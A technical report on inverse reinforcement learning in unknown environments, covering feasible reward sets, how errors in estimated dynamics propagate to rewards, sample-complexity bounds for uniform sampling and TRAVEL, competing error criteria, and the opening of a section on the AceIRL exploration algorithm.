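# Exploration strategies and regret bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments

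## Why must a reward learner explore its environment?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function that explains an agent's observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given behaviour optimal, and much of the later theory builds on their result.

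Inverse reinforcement learning is useful in practice because people find it hard to write down what they want and much easier to demonstrate it, as Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) point out in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward function recovered from a demonstration can help explain the expert's choices, and it can also be used to train another agent in a different environment.

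Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume the learner already knows how the environment responds to actions. A learner without that knowledge has to gather it by acting. Watching the expert is not enough, because a reward explains the expert's behaviour only if that behaviour is optimal under it, and which behaviour is optimal depends on how the environment responds.

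### Environments, policies and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process. Apart from its reward function, it consists of S states, A actions, a horizon of H steps, a start state, and the dynamics (or transition model), which are the probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. In each episode, the learner begins in the start state and acts for H steps. At each step it picks an action and moves to a next state that depends only on the current state and action. Some papers let the dynamics change from step to step, and others use an infinite horizon with discounted rewards. The arguments below need only small changes in either case.

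A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting: $\pi_h(a|s)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Now add a reward $r_h(s,a)$. The value $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the total reward that the policy expects to collect from step $h$ to the end, starting in $s$. The Q-function $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The Bellman equations tie the two together:

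$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}^\pi(s'), \qquad V_h^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a|s)\,Q_h^\pi(s,a),$$

with $V_{H+1}^\pi = 0$, because nothing follows the last step. The difference $Q_h^\pi(s,a) - V_h^\pi(s)$ is the advantage of $a$, the gain from deviating once. A policy is optimal if no deviation gains anything, that is, if the advantage is zero or negative for every state, action and step. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, note that this condition covers even states which no policy can reach. It is stricter than the usual definition of optimality, though common in this literature.

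The rest of this report uses the occupancy measure $d_h^\pi(s,a)$, the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The probability of being in $s'$ at step $h+1$ is the sum of $d_h^\pi(s,a)\,P(s'|s,a)$ over all pairs $(s,a)$. The value of a policy from the start state is the sum of $d_h^\pi(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)$ over all steps and pairs, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every reward function.

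### The rewards that explain an expert

Given an expert policy $\pi^E$ and an environment without a reward, inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes $\pi^E$ optimal. A reward of zero for every action is a trivial solution, because it makes every policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, so more demonstrations would not solve the problem.

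Older methods pick one reward by an extra criterion, such as the largest margin between the expert's behaviour and the alternatives. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) instead studies the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal in the given environment. This set includes the expert's true reward.

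An explicit formula for the set takes three steps. Suppose that $r$ is feasible, and write $V_h(s)$ for the expert's value under $r$.

1. Every action that the expert plays has zero advantage, so for those actions $Q_h(s,a) = V_h(s)$.
2. Every action that the expert never plays falls short of $V_h(s)$ by some amount $A_h(s,a) \ge 0$. (With a subscript, $A$ is this shortfall; alone, it is the number of actions.) Both cases fit in one line: $Q_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{expert never takes } a]$, where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds at $(s,h)$ and 0 otherwise.
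3. The Bellman equation rearranges to $r_h(s,a) = Q_h(s,a) - \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')$. Putting the second step into this gives

$$r_h(s,a) = -A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{expert never takes } a] + V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s').$$

The converse also holds. For any numbers $V_h(s)$ with $V_{H+1} = 0$ and any non-negative $A_h(s,a)$, the formula defines a reward $r$. By backward induction from the last step, the expert's value under this $r$ is $V_h$, and no deviation increases it. The formula therefore generates all the feasible rewards and no others.

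Lindner and colleagues print a plus before the last term, but the minus printed by Zhao and colleagues is correct. The proof in Lindner and colleagues' appendix also starts from the right identity, $r$ equal to $Q$ minus the expected next value. With a plus, substituting the reward back into the Bellman equation gives the intended $Q$ plus an extra $2\sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')$. The extra term differs between actions, so the expert's action may not have the highest value. Metelli and colleagues (2023) restate the lemma with the minus.

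Metelli and colleagues (2021) read the formula as a sum of two parts. The term with $A_h$ penalises the actions that the expert avoids, and it doesn't depend on the environment. How often the expert picks each of the other actions doesn't matter. An expert that splits its choices evenly between two actions has the same feasible set as one that splits them 90 to 10, since an optimal agent mixes only among equally good actions. The remaining part, $V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')$, depends on the environment but not on the expert. It moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing which actions are best, which is called reward shaping.

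If the expert always plays one action per state and step, there are HS values $V_h(s)$ to choose and HS(A − 1) shortfalls for the avoided actions. That makes HSA free numbers, as many as the reward function has entries, so the feasible set is a full-dimensional cone in the space of all reward functions. Watching such an expert for longer never shrinks the cone to a point or lowers its dimension.

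*Reward Compatibility* (2025) treats the feasible set as a purely theoretical tool because no algorithm can print infinitely many rewards. A learner can still hold a finite description of the set, namely an estimate of $P$ and a list of the expert's actions, which anyone can use to test whether a proposed reward belongs. Zhao and colleagues take roughly this approach, with algorithms that return a rule for turning each choice of $V$ and $A$ into a reward.

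Either way, the description depends on the dynamics $P$. The expert's actions determine which shortfalls the formula includes, and $P$ determines where the cone lies in the space of rewards. A learner that knows the expert's policy exactly but has the wrong estimate of $P$ will describe the wrong cone.

### Two paths

In an example from Lindner and colleagues, four paths lead to different objects, and the expert may recommend the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure because the treasure is so hard to reach.

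An agent in the start state can choose between two actions. The safe action always leads to item C. The risky action leads to item T with probability $p$, and otherwise to an empty field. Only the items carry reward, with nonnegative values $r_C$ and $r_T$. The expert chooses the safe action.

The safe action is worth $r_C$ and the risky one $p \cdot r_T$. The expert's choice is optimal exactly when

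$$r_C \ge p \cdot r_T.$$

The general formula gives the same answer. Choosing a path earns no reward, so the entry for the safe action gives $V_1 = r_C$ at the start. The entry for the risky action then gives a shortfall of $r_C - p \cdot r_T$, which must not be negative.

How much the expert's behaviour reveals about the value of T therefore depends on $p$. If $p = 0.1$, the expert would walk past T even if it were worth up to 10 times as much as C, so walking past it is only weak evidence against the treasure. If $p = 0.9$, the same action is strong evidence, because it implies that T is worth at most 1.11 times as much as C.

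The expert's trajectories don't distinguish these environments, because each one consists of the start, the safe action and item C. A thousand demonstrations with $p = 0.1$ are identical to a thousand with $p = 0.9$. A learner who knows nothing about $p$ can be sure that a reward is feasible only if $r_T \le r_C$, which makes it feasible for every $p$. If $r_C > 0$, it also cannot rule out any value of $r_T$. To learn more, it has to take the risky path many times and count how often it reaches T.

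A learner that only has to perform as well as the expert does not need to explore. It takes the safe path and earns what the expert earns under every possible pair of rewards, because its occupancy measure is the same as the expert's. This supervised copying is called behavioural cloning. In larger environments, a small mistake can take the learner into states that the demonstrations never covered, but in this one a single demonstration is enough.

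Learning the reward is still useful because it helps explain the expert's behavior and because the environment may change. Metelli and colleagues (2021) argue that a reward function can be transferred to a new environment, while a cloned policy is tied to the old one. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for C and 5 for T. With $p = 0.1$, the risky path is worth 0.5, so the expert is right to avoid it. If someone repairs the path and $p$ rises to 0.5, the risky path becomes worth 2.5, but the copier still collects 1.

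A reward learner that had wrongly guessed $p = 0.9$ in the old environment would do no better. It would estimate that T is worth at most 1.11 and the repaired path at most 0.56, so it would stay on the safe path.

But the example also shows that exploring the old environment may not reveal the best action in a new one. Even a learner that knows exactly that $p = 0.1$ can infer only that T is worth between 0 and 10. On the repaired path, the risky action is better if T is worth more than 2 and worse if it is worth less, and the learner cannot tell from the old evidence which is true. Metelli and colleagues (2021) deal with this by assuming that every reward feasible in the old environment is also feasible in the new one. In the two-path example, this assumption holds when the risky path is no easier in the new environment than in the old, and fails when someone repairs the path.

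*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of how experts behave, a reward learnt under one set of dynamics may not have the same optimal policies as the true reward under different dynamics. Further demonstrations in changed environments can reduce this mismatch. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner with a budget chooses the dynamics under which the expert will demonstrate and aims for a reward that works across a family of environments.

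So exploration is necessary for describing the feasible set, and often insufficient for choosing within it.

### What the learner can observe

How hard it is to learn $p$ depends on the learner's access to the environment. The literature covers four kinds of access, and results proved under one often imply little about the others.

| Access | What the learner can do | How it learns $p$ in the example |
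|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics | Read off $P(s'\|s,a)$ for every state and action | It already has it |
| Generative model (simulator) | Sample the outcome of any action in any state, without travelling there | It samples the risky action as often as it likes |
| Online access | Play episodes from the start state | It walks the risky path, one attempt per episode |
| Fixed dataset | Study trajectories that someone else collected | It counts arrivals, if the data contain any attempts |

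In their 2007 Bayesian treatment of inverse reinforcement learning, Ramachandran and Amir assume the dynamics are known, so the learner has no need to explore. Both Metelli papers use a generative model, so the learner still needs data but can sample all states and actions evenly without having to navigate to them.

An online learner must also reach a state before it can collect observations there. This matters little in the two-path example, because the risky action is available in the first state. But if there were a second fork just behind the treasure, a learner with $p = 0.1$ would reach it once in ten episodes at best. Collecting a hundred observations there would take a hundred samples with a simulator but about a thousand episodes online. A state that no policy reaches stays unknown, which conflicts with a definition of optimality that covers every state. Online guarantees therefore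 measure error in ways that give little or no weight to states the learner can seldom or never visit.

What a learner can infer from a fixed dataset depends on which policy collected it. Zhao and colleagues assume that some behaviour policy generated the trajectories, and their guarantee for any other policy weakens as that policy visits state-action pairs that are rare in the data. If the expert alone generated the data, they can still guarantee that the learned reward assigns nearly the right values along the expert's own path. In the two-path example, a learner could meet that guarantee without knowing anything about $p$.

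Information about the expert also comes in different forms, and the form matters as much as the access to the environment. Metelli and colleagues (2021) make the most generous assumption, that the learner can ask for the expert's action in any state. In the online setting of Zhao and colleagues, the learner gets an answer only in the states it visits. The answer is either an action drawn from the expert's policy or a yes or no to whether the expert might take the action the learner just took.

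The first kind of answer needs an assumption that yes-or-no answers do not. If an expert plays some action only once in a million visits to a state, it is nearly impossible to tell by sampling which actions the expert avoids. Zhao and colleagues therefore require every action the expert uses to have at least some minimum probability.

In the simplest setting, the learner has a fixed set of demonstrations recorded in advance. These cover only the states the expert passes through, so they don't show what the expert would do in other states. This gap matters for reward learning because a feasible reward must make the expert's behavior optimal in those states too. It matters much less for a learner that just imitates the expert, which doesn't need to visit them.

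### Two goals and two yardsticks

Recovering rewards and matching the expert are thus separate goals, and a method for one may not work for the other. Lindner and colleagues explicitly distinguish their work from imitation learning, which aims to reproduce the expert's policy or its performance. Many imitation methods do use reward functions, but only to compare the learner with the expert, with no claim that the reward function they find is the correct one.

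Sample complexity is the amount of data that is enough to keep the error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Papers differ in how they define this error, particularly when the learner estimates a set, and in whether they count data in episodes or transitions. An episode contains $H$ transitions, so a bound in episodes looks $H$ times smaller than the same bound in transitions. Expert data may need to be counted separately. In the online setting of Zhao and colleagues, every step of every episode also uses one answer from the expert, which a count of episodes does not show explicitly.

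Regret is the learner's total shortfall against the expert over all the episodes it plays. In the earlier environment, where C is worth 1, T is worth 5 and $p = 0.1$, each attempt at the risky path earns 0.5 less than the expert on average. If a learner makes a hundred attempts to estimate $p$, they add a hundred episodes to its sample complexity, however well they go, and an average of 50 to its regret. The copier has no regret, but it learns nothing about $p$.

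This calculation used the true rewards, which the learner does not have. Apprenticeship regret, the version that suits the inverse problem, therefore uses the worst cost function in a given class. Lindner and colleagues use the word "regret" more loosely. The "normalized regret" in their experiments is the shortfall of one final policy, divided by the gap between the best and the worst possible policy. It is not summed over episodes, so a learner can score perfectly on it after any number of poor attempts.

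## How do errors about the dynamics become errors about the reward?

After exploring its environment, a learner has an estimate $\hat P$ of the dynamics and an estimate $\hat\pi^E$ of the expert's policy. Putting both into the formula for feasible rewards gives an estimated feasible set. The amount of exploration needed depends on how far this set can be from the true one. Metelli and colleagues (2021) bounded this distance for discounted problems, and Lindner and colleagues extended the result to episodes of H steps.

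### The error-propagation theorem

Take any reward $r$ in the true feasible set, generated by some values $V$ and shortfalls $A$. Put the same $V$ and $A$ into the formula, but with $\hat P$ and $\hat\pi^E$ in place of the true quantities. The resulting reward $\hat r$ makes the estimated expert optimal in the estimated environment, so it belongs to the estimated set. Write $I_h(s,a)$ for the bracket $\mathbf{1}[\text{expert never takes } a]$ and $\hat I_h(s,a)$ for its value under the estimated policy. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

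$$|r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)| \;\le\; A_h(s,a)\,\big|I_h(s,a)-\hat I_h(s,a)\big| \;+\; \Big|\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'|s,a)-\hat P(s'|s,a)\big)V_{h+1}(s')\Big|.$$

Every true feasible reward therefore has a corresponding reward in the estimated set, and the distance between them splits into an error about the expert and an error about the dynamics. The dynamics part is the error in the expected value of the next state. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then $V_{h+1}$ is at most $(H-h)R_{\max}$, so the same error in $\hat P$ can cause a larger error in the reward early in an episode than late.

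Lindner and colleagues print the bound as $A_h\,|\pi^E_h-\hat\pi^E_h| + \sum_{s'} V_{h+1}(s')\,|P-\hat P|$. Moving the absolute value inside the sum only loosens the bound, but replacing the indicators with probabilities makes it incorrect unless the expert and its estimate are both deterministic. Suppose an episode has one step, the expert always plays $b$, and the estimate plays $a$ with probability 0.01 and $b$ otherwise. A reward of 0 for $b$ and −1 for $a$ is feasible for the expert. Any reward feasible for the estimate must be equal for both actions, so it differs from the expert's reward by at least 0.5 for at least one action, while the printed bound is only 0.01. Metelli and colleagues (2023) keep the indicators.

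The theorem also holds with the two sets swapped, but then the learner must know more about the expert. Metelli and colleagues (2021) note that knowing one expert action per state is enough to find an estimated match for every true reward. To find a true match for every estimated reward, the learner must know all the actions the expert plays, because it might otherwise penalise an expert action that no true reward penalises. If the expert is deterministic, observing its action once in each state (and at each step, if the policy changes over time) is enough for both directions.

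### A hundred walks on the risky path

In the two-path example, the safe choice implies that treasure T is worth at most $1/p$ times as much as item C. Suppose $p = 0.1$, so the correct limit is 10, and the learner estimates $p$ by trying the risky path 100 times. The share of attempts that reach T has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9/100}=0.03$. If the estimate is one standard error too high, at 0.13, the limit falls to 7.7. If it is one standard error too low, at 0.07, the limit rises to 14.3.

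The errors are lopsided because the learner divides by $\hat p$, and they get worse as $p$ shrinks. With $p = 0.01$, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 attempts reaches T. The learner then estimates $\hat p = 0$, which puts no limit on the treasure's value.

The theorem describes the same error in another way. Under the true feasible reward with C worth 1 and T worth 10, both paths are equally good. With $\hat p = 0.13$, the formula keeps these values and assigns a reward of $1 - 0.13\times10 = -0.3$ to choosing the risky path. This negative reward cancels the extra value that the wrong estimate gives the path. Its size, 0.3, is the value of T times the error in $p$.

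A reward of −0.3 is not allowed if rewards must be nonnegative. Metelli and colleagues (2023) point out that in both earlier versions of the theorem, the partner reward $\hat r$ may fall outside the permitted range. For rewards between −1 and 1, rescaling fixes this. Let $\rho$ be the largest possible difference between $r$ and $\hat r$ in any entry. Dividing $\hat r$ by $1+\rho$ brings it back into range and leaves the same policies optimal. Its distance from $r$ is then at most $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, which is the form of their bound.

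The construction also requires being able to change the reward of a single action. In one of the paper's counterexamples, rewards can depend only on the state. The expert's action leads to a good state with probability $1/2+\varepsilon/4$ and otherwise to a bad one, while the alternative leads to each with probability $1/2$. The true reward is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, so the expert's action is optimal. If the learner estimates the expert's probability of reaching the good state as $1/2-\varepsilon/4$, that action is optimal only if the bad state's reward is at least as high as the good state's. (The paper reverses this inequality, but its conclusion requires this direction.) The closest such reward is 0 in both states, which is a distance of 1 from the true reward however small $\varepsilon$ is. Similar jumps occur if the reward must be the same at every step. So a restriction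 that makes rewards easier to interpret can also make them much more sensitive to errors in the dynamics.

### From a wrong reward to a worse policy

An error in the reward matters to a planner only if it changes what the planner does. Let $\pi^*$ be optimal for $r$ and $\hat\pi$ optimal for $\hat r$, both in the true environment. Then $\hat\pi$ collects at least as much of $\hat r$ as $\pi^*$ does. Adding that inequality to the difference in value under $r$, and writing all values in terms of occupancy measures, gives

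$$V_1^{\pi^*}(s_1;r)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1;r)\;\le\;\sum_{h,s,a}\big(d_h^{\pi^*}(s,a)-d_h^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\big)\big(r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)\big).$$

Here $s_1$ is the start state, and the notation now includes the reward. A reward error at a state-action pair adds nothing to the shortfall if both policies visit that pair equally often, and little if both rarely reach it. If no entry of the reward is off by more than $C$, the shortfall is at most $2HC$, because each occupancy measure sums to 1 at every step.

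### Uniform sampling with a simulator

These two results give a complete method for a learner with a simulator. In the version of Lindner and colleagues, each query names a state, an action and a step, and returns a next state and an expert action. The learner spreads its queries evenly over all SAH combinations. After $n$ queries about one of them, the possible error in that entry of the reward is

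$$C_h(s,a)=(H-h)R_{\max}\,\min\!\Big(1,\;2\sqrt{2\ell/n}\Big),\qquad \ell=\log\!\big(24\,SAH\,n^2/\delta\big).$$

The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of $n$ independent observations strays from its mean. The logarithm $\ell$ makes the bound hold for all entries and all sample sizes together, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The learner stops when H times the largest $C_h(s,a)$ is at most $\varepsilon/2$. (The main text of the paper has $\varepsilon$, but the proof needs the half to absorb the factor of 2 in the shortfall.)

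Solving the stopping rule for $n$ gives $32\,H^4R_{\max}^2\,\ell/\varepsilon^2$ queries per combination, and multiplying by SAH gives a total of order

$$\frac{H^5R_{\max}^2\,SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithms, counted in single transitions. The next state may be worth up to $H R_{\max}$, and the errors of up to H steps add up, so the total error scales with $H^2R_{\max}$. Errors shrink only with the square root of the number of samples, which turns this into $H^4R_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$. The fifth H is there because the learner samples each step separately, and SA counts the state-action pairs. If the true reward is known not to depend on the step, Lindner and colleagues save one factor of H.

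The rule's constants are large. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, $R_{\max}=1$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, it requires about 14 million samples per combination, or 5.7 billion in total. In the paper's experiments on a version of the path example with four chains of states, uniform sampling needed about 1,900 samples to bring the normalized regret below 0.4. This target is much weaker, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the formula is clearly better for comparing growth rates than for planning an experiment.

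The proof also has a gap, because it applies the shortfall inequality to a policy planned in the estimated environment, while the inequality assumes planning in the true one. A later proof in the same appendix includes the missing error and gets a factor of 4 instead of 2, so the order of the bound doesn't change.

A more important omission is a factor of $S$, the number of states. Hoeffding's inequality works for one value function $V$ fixed before the data arrive. The feasible set contains infinitely many, and some are high at exactly the next states whose probabilities $\hat P$ overestimates. To cover all of them at once, Metelli and colleagues (2023) bound the total error $\sum_{s'}|P-\hat P|$, which can require up to $S$ times as many samples. Zhao and colleagues found the same factor missing from the bound that Lindner and colleagues give for their exploring algorithm. The bound above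 holds for one reward chosen in advance, but becomes $H^5R_{\max}^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ for the whole set.

Metelli and colleagues (2023) also prove that any method with a simulator needs at least on the order of $H^3SA(\log(1/\delta)+S)/\varepsilon^2$ samples to keep the error in each reward entry within $\varepsilon$, and that uniform sampling matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. Keeping the error in values within $\varepsilon$ requires reward entries about $H$ times more accurate, which restores the two missing factors of $H$ in the sample count.

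### TRAVEL: sampling where it matters

Uniform sampling samples unpromising actions as often as promising ones. TRAVEL (Metelli et al., 2021) instead concentrates on the state-action pairs that could change a decision. It assumes a deterministic expert, a simulator of the source environment in which the expert acts, and full knowledge of the target environment in which the learner will later use the reward.

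1. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, chosen by the user, picks one reward from the current estimated set.
2. The learner considers all policies that come within $4\varepsilon_k$ of the best value for this reward in the target environment, where $\varepsilon_k$ is its current error bound. With high probability, these include the optimal policies it needs to compare.
3. It divides the next batch of queries so that, for the worst of these policies, the reward uncertainty added up along the policy's path is as small as possible.
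4. It draws the samples, updates its estimates, and stops once the error bound is at most $\varepsilon$.

Let $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ be the discount factors of the source and target, so that $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the role of H. If the algorithm stops in round $K$, the number of samples it takes from a pair $(s,a)$ is, up to logarithms, at most the smaller of

$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2}{(1-\gamma')^2(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon_K^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\Delta(s,a)^2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon_{K-1}^2}{\varepsilon_K^2},$$

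where $\Delta(s,a)$ is how much worse $a$ is than the best action in $s$ in the target environment. Summed over all pairs, the expression on the left is the bound for uniform sampling. The one on the right is smaller for clearly bad actions, provided that the error bound did not fall too steeply in the last round. Small batches help with this, but the learner then has to solve the allocation problem more often. The gaps $\Delta$ also depend on which reward the user's algorithm picks, so nobody can work out the saving beforehand.

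In a chain environment with 6 states and 10 actions, TRAVEL reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples of uniform sampling, although uniform sampling looked better when there were few samples. Lindner and colleagues later compared the two on other problems, with TRAVEL modified to use the estimated environment as its target. TRAVEL needed about 1,560 samples on the four-path problem, compared with 1,900 for uniform sampling, and 27 on random environments, compared with 22. With larger batches, its count on the four-path problem was exactly 2,000 or 4,000 in all 50 runs. One batch was probably always enough, in which case these counts reflect the batch size rather than TRAVEL's efficiency.

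Metelli and colleagues (2021) also tested whether the learned reward transfers. In a 3-by-3 grid, an obstacle in the central cell throws the agent back with some probability, which was 0.8 in the expert's environment. Behavioural cloning did worse as the probability in the target environment moved away from 0.8, while TRAVEL recovered a reward that led to an optimal policy. From the feasible rewards, TRAVEL had chosen the one that makes the expert's actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin. On random environments, picking a feasible reward at random gave much slower progress than using such rules, so some of the success in transfer comes from how the reward is chosen within the feasible set.

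### Three meanings of "close"

All these bounds promise an estimated set close to the true one, but the papers define closeness differently. Metelli and colleagues (2021) compare optimal Q-functions. For a given true reward $r$, the estimated set must contain some $\hat r$ with

$$\max_{s,a}\big|Q^*(s,a;r)-Q^*(s,a;\hat r)\big|\le\varepsilon$$

in the target environment, and for a given estimated reward, the true set must contain a match in the same sense. Call this the uniform criterion, since all states count equally. It suits a simulator, but an online learner cannot meet it if some state is out of reach.

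Lindner and colleagues instead measure the performance of the resulting policy from the start state. Their Definition 2 has two conditions.

- Recall: for every true feasible $r$ there is an estimated feasible $\hat r$ such that any policy $\hat\pi$ that is optimal for $\hat r$ in the estimated environment satisfies $\max_a|Q_1^{*}(s_1,a;r)-Q_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1,a;r)|\le\varepsilon$, with both Q-functions computed in the true environment.
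- Precision: for every estimated feasible $\hat r$ there is a true feasible $r$ for which the same inequality holds.

Both conditions are needed. A learner could get perfect recall by returning every conceivable reward, or perfect precision by returning only the zero reward, which is always feasible.

Zhao and colleagues compare rewards in pairs. They treat the formula for feasible rewards as a mapping from $(V,A)$ to a reward, and require the true and estimated mappings to give similar results for the same input. To compare two rewards, they follow a policy $\pi$ in the true environment and average the difference in value over the states it visits:

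$$d^\pi(r,\hat r)=\max_h\;\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi}\big|V_h^\pi(s_h;r)-V_h^\pi(s_h;\hat r)\big|.$$

The mapping metric is the largest such difference over all policies $\pi$ and all inputs $(V,A)$ within a bounded range. States that no policy can reach do not affect it, and states that are hard to reach get little weight.

| Criterion | What must be close | Which states count | Do errors in the dynamics count if the expert's policy is known? |
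|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Optimal Q-functions | All, equally | Yes |
| Recall and precision | Performance of the planned policy | Those that affect value from the start | No |
| Mapping metric | Values of each policy under paired rewards | Those a policy visits, by frequency | Yes |

The "no" in the last column is the main finding of Zhao and colleagues about the recall-and-precision criterion. Lindner and colleagues had called their criterion the stronger requirement, because Metelli and colleagues (2021) take the target environment as known. But when planning uses the estimated environment, the errors in $\hat P$ and $\hat r$ can cancel. For any $V$ and $A$, the formula builds a reward under which each action the expert avoids falls short by exactly $A_h(s,a)$. This holds for $r$ in the true environment and for $\hat r$ in the estimated one, so the same policies are optimal in both.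 If the learner knows the expert's policy, its distance from the truth is therefore zero under this criterion, whatever $\hat P$ is.

Their counterexample takes this to an extreme. In the true environment every action leads to state 1, and in the estimated one every action leads to state 2. The expert always plays action 1, the learner knows this, and episodes start in state 1. By the argument just given, the recall-and-precision distance is 0. For the mapping metric, take two steps, set $V$ to 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, and set all shortfalls to 0. The true mapping gives a reward of $1-1=0$ at the first step and 1 at the second. The estimated mapping gives $1-0=1$ at the first step, because it expects to land in the worthless state 2, and 1 at the second. In the true environment the agent stays in state 1, so its total is 1 under the true reward and 2 under the estimated one. The mapping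 distance is at least 1. (The published proof places this gap at the second step, where the two values are in fact equal, but the result stands.)

This example is weaker than it seems, though, because the two environments have the same feasible set. No action affects the next state in either one, so a reward is feasible exactly when the expert's action has the highest immediate reward. The distance of 1 arises only because the same $(V,A)$ corresponds to a different reward in the set for each environment. A learner that returned the whole estimated set would make no error.

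In the two-path example, let $p=0.1$ and suppose the learner estimates $\hat p=0.01$. A reward of 1 for C and 50 for T is feasible under this estimate, since the risky path seems to be worth only 0.5. A planner with the same wrong estimate takes the safe path, as the expert does, and the error is zero under the recall-and-precision criterion. In the true environment, the risky path would be worth 5 under that reward, so the reward does not explain the expert's choice.

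This makes the bound for uniform sampling less informative about the recall-and-precision criterion. With a deterministic expert, a learner could meet that criterion exactly by asking for the expert's action once in each state at each step, SH queries in all, and making up the dynamics. Uniform sampling guarantees more, because its stopping rule limits the error in every entry of the reward. But the criterion doesn't require this accuracy, so it gives no reason for a learner to explore.

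The mapping metric does require it, but sometimes counts a relabelling as an error. Metelli and colleagues (2023) suggest that learners without a simulator instead compare the sets as sets, but measure the distance between two rewards by their average difference along the worst policy's path. This distance would be 0 in the counterexample and positive on the two paths.

### Why an estimated reward should not exceed the true one

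A learner with data from only one good policy $\pi$, such as the expert's, may be able to make $d^\pi(r,\hat r)$ small, but that doesn't make $\hat r$ safe to plan with. In the two-path example with $p=0.1$, suppose the true values are 1 for C and 5 for T, and the estimated values are 1 and 20. The two rewards agree along the expert's safe path. But the risky path is worth 2 under the estimate, so a planner that knows the true dynamics takes it and collects 0.5 on average.

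Zhao and colleagues rule this out with a monotonicity condition: $\hat r_h(s,a)\le r_h(s,a)$ for every state, action and step. Let $\pi$ be within $\bar\varepsilon$ of optimal under $r$, let $d^\pi(r,\hat r)\le\varepsilon$, and let the planner find a policy $\hat\pi$ within $\varepsilon'$ of optimal under $\hat r$. Then, for values from the start state,

$$V^*(r)\le V^\pi(r)+\bar\varepsilon\le V^\pi(\hat r)+\varepsilon+\bar\varepsilon\le V^{\hat\pi}(\hat r)+\varepsilon'+\varepsilon+\bar\varepsilon\le V^{\hat\pi}(r)+\varepsilon'+\varepsilon+\bar\varepsilon.$$

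Only the last inequality uses monotonicity. Without monotonicity, $\hat\pi$ might perform well under $\hat r$ but poorly under $r$. (The paper states the result with $2\bar\varepsilon$, but this chain of inequalities requires only $\bar\varepsilon$.) If $\hat r$ is accurate for all policies, the planner doesn't need monotonicity, since dropping it then adds at most another $\varepsilon$ to the error.

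To ensure the condition holds, Zhao and colleagues subtract a penalty from each entry of the estimated reward. The penalty is at least as large as the possible error in that entry, so it is high for actions with little data and shrinks as samples accumulate. In the two-path example, a learner that had never tried the risky path would subtract a large penalty from that path's reward, and the planner would keep to the expert's path. An optimism bonus does the opposite, raising the estimated value of rarely tried actions so that the learner tries them.

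The penalised reward may no longer belong to the estimated feasible set. If the expert's action has less data than an alternative, it receives a larger penalty and can look slightly worse than that alternative. The learner accepts a less exact explanation of the expert so that the reward doesn't lead a planner into unexplored parts of the environment.

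## How does AceIRL choose where to explore?

Uniform sampling and TRAVEL both rely on a simulator. Lindner and colleagues designed AceIRL, short for "Active exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning", for a learner that has to reach a state before it can study it. In each round, the learner plays a batch of $N_E$ episodes with one exploration policy, and at every step it records the next state and an action drawn from the expert's policy. It then updates its estimates and computes the exploration policy for the next batch.

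In AceIRL's greedy version, the learner explores where its uncertainty is currently highest. In the full version, it predicts how much each exploration policy would reduce that uncertainty, and counts only the uncertainty that could affect the final plan.

### Uncertainty about a single reward

Both versions start from the same bound on the error in each reward entry as uniform sampling, $C_h(s,a) = (H-h)R_{\max}\min\left(1, 2\sqrt{2\ell/n_h(s,a)}\right)$. Here $n_h(s,a)$ is now the number of times the learner has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $\ell$ is the same logarithm as before. In this section, as in the paper, steps run from 0 to $H-1$, so $H-h$ steps remain at step $h$. The dynamics do not change over time, so Lindner and colleagues pool the visits from all steps to estimate $P$. But $C_h$ counts only visits at step $h$, so it overstates the error that comes from the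 dynamics.

With S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and $\delta=0.1$, cutting $C_h(s,a)$ to a tenth of its cap requires $2\sqrt{2\ell/n}=0.1$, or $n=800\,\ell$. Since $\ell=\log(96{,}000\,n^2)$ also grows with $n$, we solve for $n$ numerically and get about 25,400 visits. The first 174 visits do not lower $C_h$, because the square-root term is still above the cap. An episode contains only one visit per step, so 25,400 visits to one pair at one step take at least 25,400 episodes, or 254,000 transitions. The same episodes also provide data about the other steps.

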